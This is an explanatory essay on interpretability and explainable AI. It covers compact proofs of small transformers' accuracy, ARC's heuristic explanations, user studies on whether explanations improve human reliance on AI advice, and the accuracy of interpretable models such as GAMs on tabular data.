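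When a manuscript has no formal version, readers have to judge how convincing its argument is, so the ratio matters again. An argument can easily look convincing despite a sign error in a long calculation. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI said that correctness was hard to establish without expert review for an earlier set of research-level problems. Experts help because they find fewer wrong proofs convincing.

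A machine-checked proof may not help anyone understand why the theorem is true. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that the advisory group OpenAI consulted still sees a need for humans to understand machine-made arguments. A formal proof also can't leave out details the way a simplified explanation does. If its author skips one necessary step, the check no longer establishes the theorem.

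### Proving something about the model

Researchers can sometimes use an explanation of a model to prove that the model is right in at least a certain share of cases. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues did this for a very simple task in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right on about 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs.

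Gross and colleagues examined the parameters to find out how the networks do this. Each network gives every number it reads a weight, which grows by a factor of about 3.4 when the number goes up by one. It then copies the number with the most weight to the output. The order of the four numbers makes almost no difference.

They then wrote 102 proof strategies, each of which gives a minimum accuracy for a network. They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations needed to carry it out. Five of the strategies show the range:

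| What the proof does | Operations, roughly | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Checks only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also uses the account of how the network weights numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Does the same without one technique for combining parts | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Approximates one minor part of the network crudely | 2 million | 0.0003% |

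The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first. It relies on the fact that one of these networks must be right about an input if it is right about all the simpler versions of that input. A simpler version keeps the input's largest and last numbers and uses at most one of its other numbers. The proof also assumes the least favourable order of the numbers, which weakens the result only slightly because order hardly matters.

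The technique missing from the fourth proof shows how understanding strengthens a guarantee. Suppose one part of a network adds 10 points to the correct answer when the last number is even and nothing when it is odd, while another part does the opposite. The correct answer always gains 10 points. A proof that takes the worst case for each part separately can guarantee only 0, because it allows the last number to be odd for the first part and even for the second. Someone who knows that both parts depend on the last number can average out the shared effect first and prove the full 10.

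Gross and colleagues measured understanding by counting the quantities each proof left unexplained. Running every input leaves about a billion, one score for each of the 64 possible answers to each input. The second proof leaves about 16,000, and the shorter ones leave between 4,000 and 8,000. So shorter proofs generally used more understanding. This is partly built into the measure, because a proof that treats fewer cases separately also needs fewer operations.

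They also compared proofs of similar length. Many of the short proofs assume that a number's weight depends only on its size. The guarantees tended to be stronger for those of the 151 networks where this assumption was closer to true. For one group of proofs, how closely the assumption held accounted for about 41% of the variation in the guaranteed accuracy.

Fidelity therefore matters more here than for explanations of single outputs. An unfaithful explanation leads to a weak guarantee but cannot lead to a false one, because the proof has to allow for the worst that the unexplained parts of the network could do. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading mechanistic explanations because the strength of the guarantee reflects the explanation's accuracy and the length of the proof reflects the explanation's simplicity.

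### Why small errors make a guarantee useless

Gross and colleagues could approximate the networks' rule for weighting numbers quite accurately as a whole. When they separately approximated each of the matrices that produce the rule, the errors were still small, but their worst possible combined effect was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting guarantee was trivial.

Errors grow in a similar way from layer to layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives the formula

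εₗ ≤ K εₗ₋₁ + ηₗ

where εₗ is the largest possible error after layer l, ηₗ is the new error from simplifying that layer, and K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If every layer adds an error of 0.01 and K is 2, the bound is about 0.3 after five layers, 10 after ten and 10 million after thirty. If the network's correct answer leads the next best by 5 points, the guarantee is already empty after nine layers.

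The real total error may be much smaller than this, because many of the individual errors cancel. A hundred independent errors of 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative, typically add up to about 0.1, but they add up to 1 if they all have the same sign. A proof can use the smaller figure only if someone proves that the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they cancel.

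Later work has not solved this problem. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes an earlier follow-up in which a more detailed account of networks trained on a type of algebra gave a stronger guarantee at the same proof length. The paper itself proposes a general recipe that would save researchers from writing a new proof by hand for every model. The recipe starts from a crosscoder, a separate network that describes activity across many layers as a combination of simpler features. For small language models that write stories, it gives meaningful bounds for single layers of one type, but not for a whole model.

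Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, work through a language model one layer at a time, computing guaranteed limits on how far simpler stand-in networks can depart from it when words are replaced with synonyms. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the departures grow in later layers. They also found inputs that produced larger departures in those layers, so the growth isn't just a weakness of the proofs. Training one stand-in with the proof in mind reduced its guaranteed maximum error by about 90%. But their method cannot yet follow a set of inputs through a whole model, so they have to construct a new set at every layer.

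### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to prevent advanced AI systems from behaving dangerously, funded the work by Gross and colleagues but considers proofs about large networks an unworkable goal. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC proposes replacing them with heuristic explanations. To build one, researchers assume that parts of a network are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection, and they get a best estimate instead of a guaranteed minimum. Mathematicians reason this way when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, which nobody has proved. The idea goes back to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu.

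For the networks that find the largest of four numbers, a heuristic explanation gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. But new information can overturn a heuristic explanation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a disaster that happens only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, the probability of disaster is one in 10¹⁸, which no realistic number of tests could reveal. If they always occur together, the probability is one in a million, and an estimate that missed the connection would be a trillion times too low. A valid proof would have allowed for the connection.

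*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores one requirement for a good method of this kind: it should not be able to predict its own errors. This requirement would rule out some bad methods, but meeting it would not show that anyone had found all the relevant connections.

In May 2026, ARC reported its best practical result so far, in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. Its researchers estimated the average output of simple networks from their weights, without running the networks. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this sometimes took less than a hundredth of the arithmetic needed to reach the same accuracy by running them on random inputs. But the networks were untrained, with random weights, and training creates connections that the method doesn't yet track. One ARC researcher wrote in an overview that ARC did not fully understand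 a single non-trivial example of how to find and use such connections.

ARC also no longer aims for simple explanations. It expects that an explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, so an algorithm would read it instead. If this worked, an explanation the doctor never saw could give her good evidence about a system. She would trust the algorithm much as she trusts a laboratory test.

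### How much detail can go?

The five proofs show that whether an explanation counts as evidence depends more on which details it leaves out than on how many. Three proofs of about the same length guarantee 70% accuracy, 35% accuracy and almost none. Guessing at random would be right 1.6% of the time, so the last guarantee is clearly uninformative. Researchers can leave out a detail without weakening the guarantee much if they can show that it makes little difference to the output. Otherwise, they have to assume the worst about it, and a few such assumptions can eliminate the guarantee.

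ARC suggests measuring whether a detail is worth including in an explanation by adding the bits of information in the explanation to the bits of surprise that remain once someone knows it. In its example, a circuit with eight yes-or-no inputs outputs "true" for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, this is 256 bits of surprise. Pointing out that the last component outputs "true" if either of its inputs is true takes 1 bit and brings the total down to about 107. Describing a further pattern in the wiring takes 15 bits and removes almost exactly 15 bits of surprise, so the total barely changes. With 7 more bits, a reader can see that one half of the circuit always gives the opposite answer to the other half. One of them must therefore be true, so no surprise is left and the total falls to 23 bits. Only this last explanation is a proof, and it depends on the 15-bit detail that barely changed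 the total when it was added.

A guarantee also needs an exact definition of a correct output. The largest of four numbers has an exact definition, but there is no formula for determining which patients have flu. Developers could prove something about the flu system's accuracy on the records of 1,000 patients whose diagnoses they already know, but they could get the exact figure by running the system on those records. A shorter proof would save some computation but would not give the doctor any guarantee about the next patient.

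## Do explanations help people tell right outputs from wrong ones?

Researchers have run many experiments to test whether explanations of wrong outputs convince people less often than explanations of right ones. Usually the participants answer a series of questions with advice from an AI system, and some also see explanations. The researchers know which advice is wrong.

### What to measure

The most useful figures are the share of right outputs that people accept and the share of wrong outputs that they accept, counted separately. Suppose the flu system is right about 800 of 1,000 patients, and the doctor must answer "flu" or "not flu", so that rejecting a wrong output always gives the right answer. She might respond in any of these ways:

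| | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | All outputs accepted | Accuracy of her decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 40% | 64% | 68% |
| Explanation that makes her more trusting | 85% | 55% | 79% | 77% |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Explanation that helps her discriminate | 90% | 30% | 78% | 86% |

In the second row, the explanation raises her trust and her accuracy without making her any better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. She accepts 15 percentage points more of both the right and the wrong outputs, and her accuracy rises because most outputs are right. It would have risen more if she had accepted everything. In the last row, she accepts slightly fewer outputs than in the second, but her decisions are much better.

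More generally, let p be the share of outputs that are right, r the share of right outputs she accepts, and w the share of wrong ones she accepts. For a yes-or-no question,

accuracy = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

If an explanation raises r and w by the same amount d, her accuracy changes by (2p − 1)d, which is a gain whenever the system is right more than half the time. She beats the system working alone only if

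(1 − w) / (1 − r) > p / (1 − p)

If a system is right 80% of the time, a user must be more than four times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one for most of her rejections to be correct. If it is right 98% of the time, she must be more than 49 times as likely. So the more accurate the system, the better explanations must help users tell wrong outputs from right ones.

This is why some researchers compare how well a person and an AI do together with how well the better of the two does alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) applied this standard to earlier studies that had reported gains from explanations. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. In every study the paper tabulated, the AI alone did better than the person and AI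 together, so the gains could have come entirely from people deferring to the AI more.

Agreement with the AI can also mislead because the doctor might have said "flu" whatever the system advised. In many experiments, researchers therefore ask participants for an answer, show them the advice, and let them change their answer. They can then count how often the advice corrected a mistake and how often it caused one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, which means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Twenty used a step-by-step procedure of this kind, but researchers still disagree about how to turn the counts into a score, so the experiments are hard to compare.

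An explanation can make someone more accurate but worse calibrated. Suppose the explanation in the second row also raised the doctor's average confidence in her decisions from 70% to 90%. She would be more accurate than before, but her overconfidence would have grown from 2 points to 13. Raising her confidence in all outputs equally would also not help her choose which to accept. For that, she needs to be more confident in right outputs than in wrong ones.

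### Explanations that persuade either way

Bansal and colleagues designed their own experiment so that deferring to the AI would not be enough. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, and analysed the results of about 100 in each group. The participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI was RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. The researchers chose questions on which it was about as accurate as people. It got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions right.

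One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Other groups also saw explanations, which for the reviews were usually words that LIME highlighted as important to the answer.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they reached 89%, which was better than either people or the AI did alone. When they also saw LIME's highlights, they reached 88%. Given how much the participants varied, the highlights are unlikely to have added more than about one percentage point. The pattern was similar on the other two tasks, with no significant improvement from explanations.

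The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explanations of the AI's answer tended to make participants more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This pattern roughly matches the second row of the table, except that the AI was about as accurate as the participants, so trusting it more helped them little.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, participants who saw explanations of its answer were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Most of the reviews it got wrong were ones that people found easy. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed some obvious errors and then relied on the AI less, but they had not planned to test this, and other differences between the tasks could explain the result.

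To test whether LIME was to blame for the disappointing results, a member of the team produced explanations by hand, and these did not significantly improve accuracy either. But they were meant to be convincing whichever answer the AI gave. For each review, the researcher chose one convincing phrase in favour of "positive" and another in favour of "negative". For the law questions, the researcher wrote an argument for every wrong option in the same tone and at about the same length as the argument for the right one. Readers therefore could not have learned much from how convincing an explanation was. Explanations that exposed a bad reason might have done better.

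Participants were nevertheless more likely to rate the AI's help as useful when they saw the handmade explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw a version of them did so, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. The figures were 65% and 49% for the books, and 63% and 45% for the law questions. A developer who asked only whether users found the system helpful would have concluded that the explanations worked.

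### Seeing the whole model

The problem could also be that LIME only approximates the model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which that cannot be the problem, because some participants saw the model itself. Across the experiments, 3,800 crowdworkers estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear regression, a formula that adds up a fixed amount for each feature. Later progress in AI hardly affects the results, because linear regression is such an old and simple kind of model.

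All the participants with a model saw the same predictions, but only some could see the formula. In most of the experiments, the formula used two features for some participants and eight for others. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, even though following them would have made their estimates of ordinary apartments more accurate.

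The more surprising result involved an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its estimate by $700,000. In the first experiment, participants who could see this formula corrected the much too high estimate less than those who could not. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

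In the third experiment, where participants estimated all the prices before learning that there was a model, the difference disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that thinking about the apartments first had helped people notice the odd ones, whereas in the earlier experiments the numbers in the formula had distracted them. They tested this in the fourth experiment by warning some participants that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who got no warning, those who saw the formula once again corrected the model less, but among those who were warned there was no significant difference, though the data don't rule one out for the strangest apartment.

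This counts against the argument that people should use models they can follow. The formula was complete and true, and its flaw was visible to anyone who thought about what $350,000 per bathroom implied. But the experiments also provide some support for transparency. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented the odd apartments by reading the formula and working out where it would fail, which they say would have been harder with a black box. Seeing the model can apparently help people who are looking for its mistakes, but distract them when they are trying to price an apartment.

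### Clinicians and a biased model

Crowdworkers know little about property in Manhattan, so experts might do better. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged how likely it was that each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

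The clinicians diagnosed two cases without AI and six with it. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a model that the researchers had deliberately biased made them for the other three. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps that explained the predictions by colouring the parts of the X-ray that had influenced them.

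Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. The AI changed this as follows:

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Explanations had a good chance of helping here, because the biased models made mistakes by responding to irrelevant features, and the heat maps highlighted those features. In one X-ray, the highlighted areas were outside the lungs, on features such as bone density that reveal a patient's age. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

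A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not what the model detected there. A clinician who sees bones highlighted has to work out that the model may be estimating the patient's age, and then decide that age is a bad reason for the diagnosis. Snow behind a wolf is much easier to recognise as a bad reason. Jabbour said that clinicians need to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

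The result is less conclusive than the university's headline suggests. Heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the accuracy lost with the biased models, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they might have made things slightly worse or recovered more than half the loss. Estimated accuracy was higher with heat maps for both the biased and standard models, as one would expect if heat maps helped people a little to tell right outputs from wrong ones. But the two standard-model groups differed by only 1.5 points, and their intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

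Other medical experiments are consistent with a benefit of about this size or none. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the predictions. The last increase, about one extra correct reading for every five surgeons, was not statistically significant.

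Some positive results cannot show whether explanations help people tell right outputs from wrong ones. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations helped clinicians, but the study included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. Anything that made clinicians trust the AI more would therefore have made them more accurate. The paper acknowledges that wrong advice could have impaired performance.

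Doctors may also fail to notice when the explanation itself is wrong. In *Painting the black box white*, Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues (2022) asked 44 cardiology residents and specialists in Siena to read 20 electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. The participants believed that the accompanying diagnoses and explanations came from an AI system. The system was simulated. Its diagnoses were right 70% of the time, and a cardiologist wrote its explanations so that 40% were incorrect or not entirely relevant.

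The doctors rated the wrong explanations slightly lower than the right ones, but the difference was not significant. Doctors who rated the explanations higher also tended to trust such systems more at the end, with a correlation of 0.71. If both findings hold, trust was related to how good the explanations seemed, which had little to do with whether they were correct. However, Cabitza and colleagues studied only 44 doctors, so they could easily have missed a moderate ability to spot the wrong explanations.

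### When people reject good advice

In other experiments, people trust the AI too little. Buijsman describes a 2023 study by Schemmer and colleagues in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They then saw the answer of an AI that was right 86% of the time and could change their own. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. Their accuracy was around 55%, so keeping it was usually a mistake.

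Buijsman also reports that accuracy was slightly lower with the AI (53.9%) than without it (55.5%). This drop is hard to reconcile with the other figures. If participants who were right 55.5% of the time had switched to the AI's answer in a random 28% of disagreements, their accuracy would have risen to about 64%. For it to fall, they would have had to switch mainly when the AI was wrong. The two accuracy figures may come from different groups, and the 72% is better evidence of underreliance than the reported drop.

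Where people are this reluctant, an explanation that only persuaded them to trust the AI more would improve their decisions. In an experiment with a poor AI or trusting users, the same explanation might make decisions worse. The effect of extra trust depends on how often the AI is right and how much people trusted it to begin with, which probably accounts for some of the disagreement between studies.

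Telling people how accurate a model is doesn't determine how much they rely on it either. In a 2019 experiment by Yin and colleagues, which Buijsman also describes, participants who learned that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, compared with 75% for those who learned that it was 60% accurate. A 35-point difference in stated accuracy therefore changed agreement by only 6 points. Experience with the model had a somewhat larger effect.

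People's views of their own ability matter too. *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch's (2026) review of research on AI and self-assessment, cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which participants who overestimated their own ability tended to reject advice they should have accepted. Explaining the AI's answer would not necessarily correct this, because the participants' mistaken belief is about their own ability.

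More accurate systems can also make people careless. Buijsman recounts a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters with an 85% accurate AI did worse overall than those with a 75% accurate one, and they spent less time and clicked less. A recruiter who has stopped looking closely at candidates will probably not look closely at explanations.

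### What has helped

The experiments on New York apartments suggest two remedies: asking people to form their own view before they see the model's output, and warning them when a case is unusual. The evidence for warnings is stronger because participants in the fourth experiment were randomly assigned to receive them. The evidence for guessing first comes from comparing the third experiment with earlier ones that also differed in other ways. But to use warnings in practice, a developer would need a way to detect unusual cases automatically, whereas Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues already knew which apartments were unusual.

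*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that general warnings about AI error made people less likely to adopt a biased AI's mistakes. Participants used a fictitious AI to classify invented tissue samples for invented diseases, so that nobody could use prior knowledge. This made the experiment well controlled, but real doctors have prior knowledge and need it to catch errors.

Showing people the case against the AI's answer has been less successful. When RoBERTa's confidence was low, Bansal and colleagues also showed some participants the best evidence for the other answer. These participants agreed with the AI less often then, as intended, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve. In each of the two sets of reviews, the AI was right about 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews, so a participant who just became more suspicious would often have rejected a right answer.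 People also have to be able to solve the problem themselves to gain from doubting the AI.

An explanation may be more useful if it helps people judge their own reasoning. Koch reports that von Zahn and colleagues (2025) found that explanations improved people's awareness of what they did and did not know, and their decisions about when to hand a task to the AI. Koch says this happened when the explanations showed clearly how human reasoning differed from the model's. If so, the doctor might learn most from seeing that the system gave heavy weight to fever when she had ignored it.

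The remaining approach is to make outputs quick and easy to check. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people may accept an output because verifying it takes too much time or attention. If a system is wrong 5% of the time and each check takes four minutes, a doctor spends 80 minutes checking for every error she finds. An explanation that cut each check to 15 seconds would reduce this to five minutes, and many people who would reasonably have skipped checking would then do it.

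Fok and Weld's condition, that the explanation should let people verify the answer, therefore seems right but incomplete, because people must also bother to verify it. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief with six cases that a language model had made up. Looking up a case is a quick and nearly decisive check, but the lawyers evidently did not look up these six. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos for the finding that people who enjoy effortful thinking less are more likely to overrely on AI. So even a well-designed explanation will probably help some users more than others.

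### Fluent reasons from language models

Bansal and colleagues wrote an argument for each option in the law questions themselves, because at the time they found no automated method that could write reasonable explanations. Language models can now produce such arguments in seconds. In this respect, the law questions, where participants read well-written arguments for wrong answers, may be a better guide to current chatbots than the LIME highlights.

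Length alone seems to persuade people. Koch describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues (2025) in which 301 participants judged how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. This result does not depend on whether the explanations matched what the model had done internally.

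Using a language model can also make people misjudge their own work. Koch reports two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, published in 2026, in which 246 and 452 people worked on LSAT-style problems. In the first, participants with a language model scored about 3 points above a reference level but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. The weakest performers usually overestimate themselves most, but this pattern flattened or disappeared when people used the model, so being good at the task did less to keep them from misjudging their performance.

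Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, found a similar result for open-ended tasks. Participants planned events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat, and some could read a plan that GPT-4 had written in early 2024. The second of two experiments randomly assigned 300 people to receive a plan or not. Those who received one became more confident in both the AI and themselves.

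Colombatto and colleagues secretly removed one important step from every GPT-4 plan. Participants who chose or relied on the AI's advice wrote more detailed plans, but they didn't check the advice thoroughly and missed key information. They read advice, not an explanation of it, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about explanations. But explanations are badly suited to catching a missing step, because even a good reason for each step in a plan doesn't show that another has been left out.

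The usual measures, which count how many outputs people accept, also tell us little when an output is a plan with one step missing, because the plan is neither wholly right nor wholly wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly point out that language models' answers can be partly correct or a matter of judgment, and that people can use some parts and ignore others. An experiment would have to score each claim or omission separately to find out whether an explanation helped.

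GPT-4 is now an old model, and more capable models make fewer mistakes. This should improve the decisions of people who accept every output, but it also makes the AI harder for anyone to improve on. If errors are rarer and better written, users also get less practice at recognising them.

### Novices, short sessions and questionnaires

Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. That may be appropriate for a system that the public will use. But a novice who cannot price an apartment has little to compare an explanation with, while an estate agent might notice the bathrooms immediately. The clinicians' results suggest that expertise does not guarantee success, but a failure by crowdworkers does not show that experts would fail too.

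These experiments also differ from ordinary work. The crowdworkers judging reviews learned after every answer whether they were right, and they earned a bonus for outperforming the AI. A doctor may not learn about a mistake for months, if at all. The AI misjudged 8 of the 50 reviews, so participants had good reason to expect errors. Someone who uses a system that fails once in 500 cases might stop looking for them. On the other hand, the participants had only one session, and people might learn over a year of use which kinds of explanation tend to accompany mistakes.

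Most of these experiments also ask people to judge one output at a time, often in less than a minute, so they can't establish whether an explanation would help an auditor with a week to examine a model or a lawyer preparing an appeal. LIME's exposure of the newsgroup classifier shows that explanations can be useful to people who study many outputs together.

The explanations may also have been poor. Afroogh and colleagues cite an analysis by Hoffman of 34 systems from 2019 to 2021, most of which gave shallow explanations. According to the analysis, explanations that users could explore and adapt helped them most to understand a system, but few developers offered these. The failures are therefore strong evidence against highlights and heat maps, but weaker evidence against explanations in general.

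Questionnaires about trust are weaker evidence than any of these experiments. In the first apartment experiment, participants rated their confidence in the two-feature formula a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than their confidence in the eight-feature black box. But they did not follow the formula's predictions any more closely, and the difference in confidence was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower apartment prices.

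Even an accurate measure of trust would not show whether the trust was deserved. The review of medical imaging describes a survey of 97 clinicians who rated one kind of heat map highly for clarity and trustworthiness. It also describes a better-controlled experiment in which 118 non-experts understood and trusted counterfactual explanations more than LIME's. A hospital could not learn from either result whether its doctors would reject wrong diagnoses more often.

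The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had mixed results. Some intervention, such as an explanation or a change to the interface, reportedly improved appropriate reliance in seven experiments, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. These counts aren't a reliable guide to how often explanations help, because they give small experiments the same weight as large ones and mix explanations with other interventions. But a developer who adds explanations can't assume that they will help, and has to test them on outputs that include mistakes.

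## Do interpretable models lose accuracy on tabular data?

A hospital that can't count on explanations to help its doctors could use a model they can follow instead. Whether diagnoses would get worse depends partly on the data. Flu symptoms, loan applications and criminal records can all be stored as tabular data, with a row for each case and a column for each feature, such as a patient's age. Interpretable models often predict about as well as black boxes on such data, though there are exceptions. There is less evidence than one might expect for the common belief that interpretable models are much less accurate in general.

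### Where the idea of a trade-off came from

The idea that interpretable models lose accuracy owes much to the statistician Leo Breiman, who invented random forests. A random forest is a collection of perhaps 100 decision trees, each grown with some random variation, which vote on every case. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) gave single trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction, and gave forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability. He called this conflict the Occam dilemma and advised people to aim for accuracy first, then try to understand the model.

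Breiman had measurements to support this. He compared forests with single trees on ten datasets, and the forests made fewer mistakes on all of them. Six of the ten show how much the benefit varied:

| Dataset | Single tree, % wrong | Forest, % wrong | Share of the tree's mistakes that the forest avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 | 4% |
| Types of glass | 30.4 | 22.0 | 28% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 | 51% |
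| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 | 64% |
| Printed letters | 12.4 | 3.4 | 73% |
| Space shuttle | 0.062 | 0.007 | 89% |

The shuttle result amounts to one mistake instead of nine in 14,500 test cases, so the difference is smaller than it looks. For diabetes, a hospital would have gained very little accuracy by giving up a decision tree that its doctors could read.

All the single trees came from CART, a program Breiman helped develop. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, objects that he treated CART's trees as if they were the best possible. CART builds a tree one split at a time, choosing whichever split helps most at that step. Suppose a hospital's records follow the two-drug rule, in which patients recover if they take exactly one of drugs A and B, and all four combinations are equally common. Half of the patients who take A recover, and so do half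 of those who don't. The same is true of B. CART therefore has no reason to split by either drug rather than by eye colour, although a tree that splits by both drugs would predict every outcome correctly. According to Rudin, newer programs that search for the best whole tree can find small, accurate ones within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets.

The chart that later spread the idea illustrates what researchers expected at the time and was not based on measurements. It comes from the explainable AI programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched in 2017. The chart ranks deep learning highest for performance and lowest for explainability, and decision trees the reverse. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, call it a "notional graph" of what "seems to be an inherent tension". No single curve could be right for every dataset,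 because trees and forests are almost equally accurate on Breiman's diabetes data but far apart on his letters data.

### Three claims in one chart

The chart combines at least three claims:

- A simpler kind of model can never be more accurate than a more complex kind.
- Simpler models are less accurate on typical datasets.
- People understand simpler models better.

A simpler model can be more accurate than a complex one on new cases, though generally not on the training data. A long formula can always match a shorter one on the training data, because the developer can set the extra terms to zero. But the long formula can also fit accidents in that data and then do worse on new cases. Rudin quotes an example from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit-scoring models at Fair Isaac and published a reply to Breiman. Hoadley's interpretable scorecard did slightly better on test cases than a colleague's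 neural network with 2,000 connection weights.

It is also doubtful that interpretable models are always easier to understand. A 2022 study in two real public-policy settings tested whether participants could anticipate a model's output and identify its most important feature, and asked how well they felt they understood the model. It found that black boxes could be as easy to understand as supposedly interpretable models, partly because extra information about a model can confuse people. But in the experiments on New York apartments, people who saw a formula with two features were the best at guessing what the model would predict. A simple form can evidently help, but people won't necessarily understand a model that researchers classify as interpretable.

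That leaves the claim about typical datasets, which researchers can test by comparing models.

### Additive models

Many recent comparisons use generalised additive models, or GAMs. A GAM has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a starting value and x₁ to xₙ are the features. Each f is a shape function, which gives one feature's contribution at each of its possible values. The function g converts the expected outcome to a scale on which contributions can be added. For a yes-or-no outcome, this scale is usually the logarithm of the odds.

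Suppose a flu model starts at −2, a temperature of 39 °C adds 1.5, and an age of 70 adds 0.3. The total is −0.2, which corresponds to a 45% chance of flu. A doctor can read both contributions off graphs, and they are the numbers the model used in its calculation, not estimates made afterwards.

In a linear model, every shape function has to be a straight line. Rudin says she knows of no criminal justice or healthcare model in which a straight line would be right for age. The risk of reoffending, for example, should fall with age and then level off, and a GAM can represent this. *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012), an early large comparison of ways to fit GAMs, describes them as more accurate than simple linear models for this reason. It also describes them as easy to interpret, because they contain no interactions between features.

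The lack of interactions is also their main weakness. In a GAM, drug A contributes the same amount whether or not the patient takes B. Under the two-drug rule, A helps patients who are not on B and harms those who are, so no GAM can represent it. The remedy is to add terms for pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A single term for the pair of drugs reproduces the two-drug rule exactly, and a doctor can read it from a four-cell grid. But pairwise terms can't represent every pattern. If there were three drugs and patients recovered only when they took exactly one or all three, the model would need a term for all three together.

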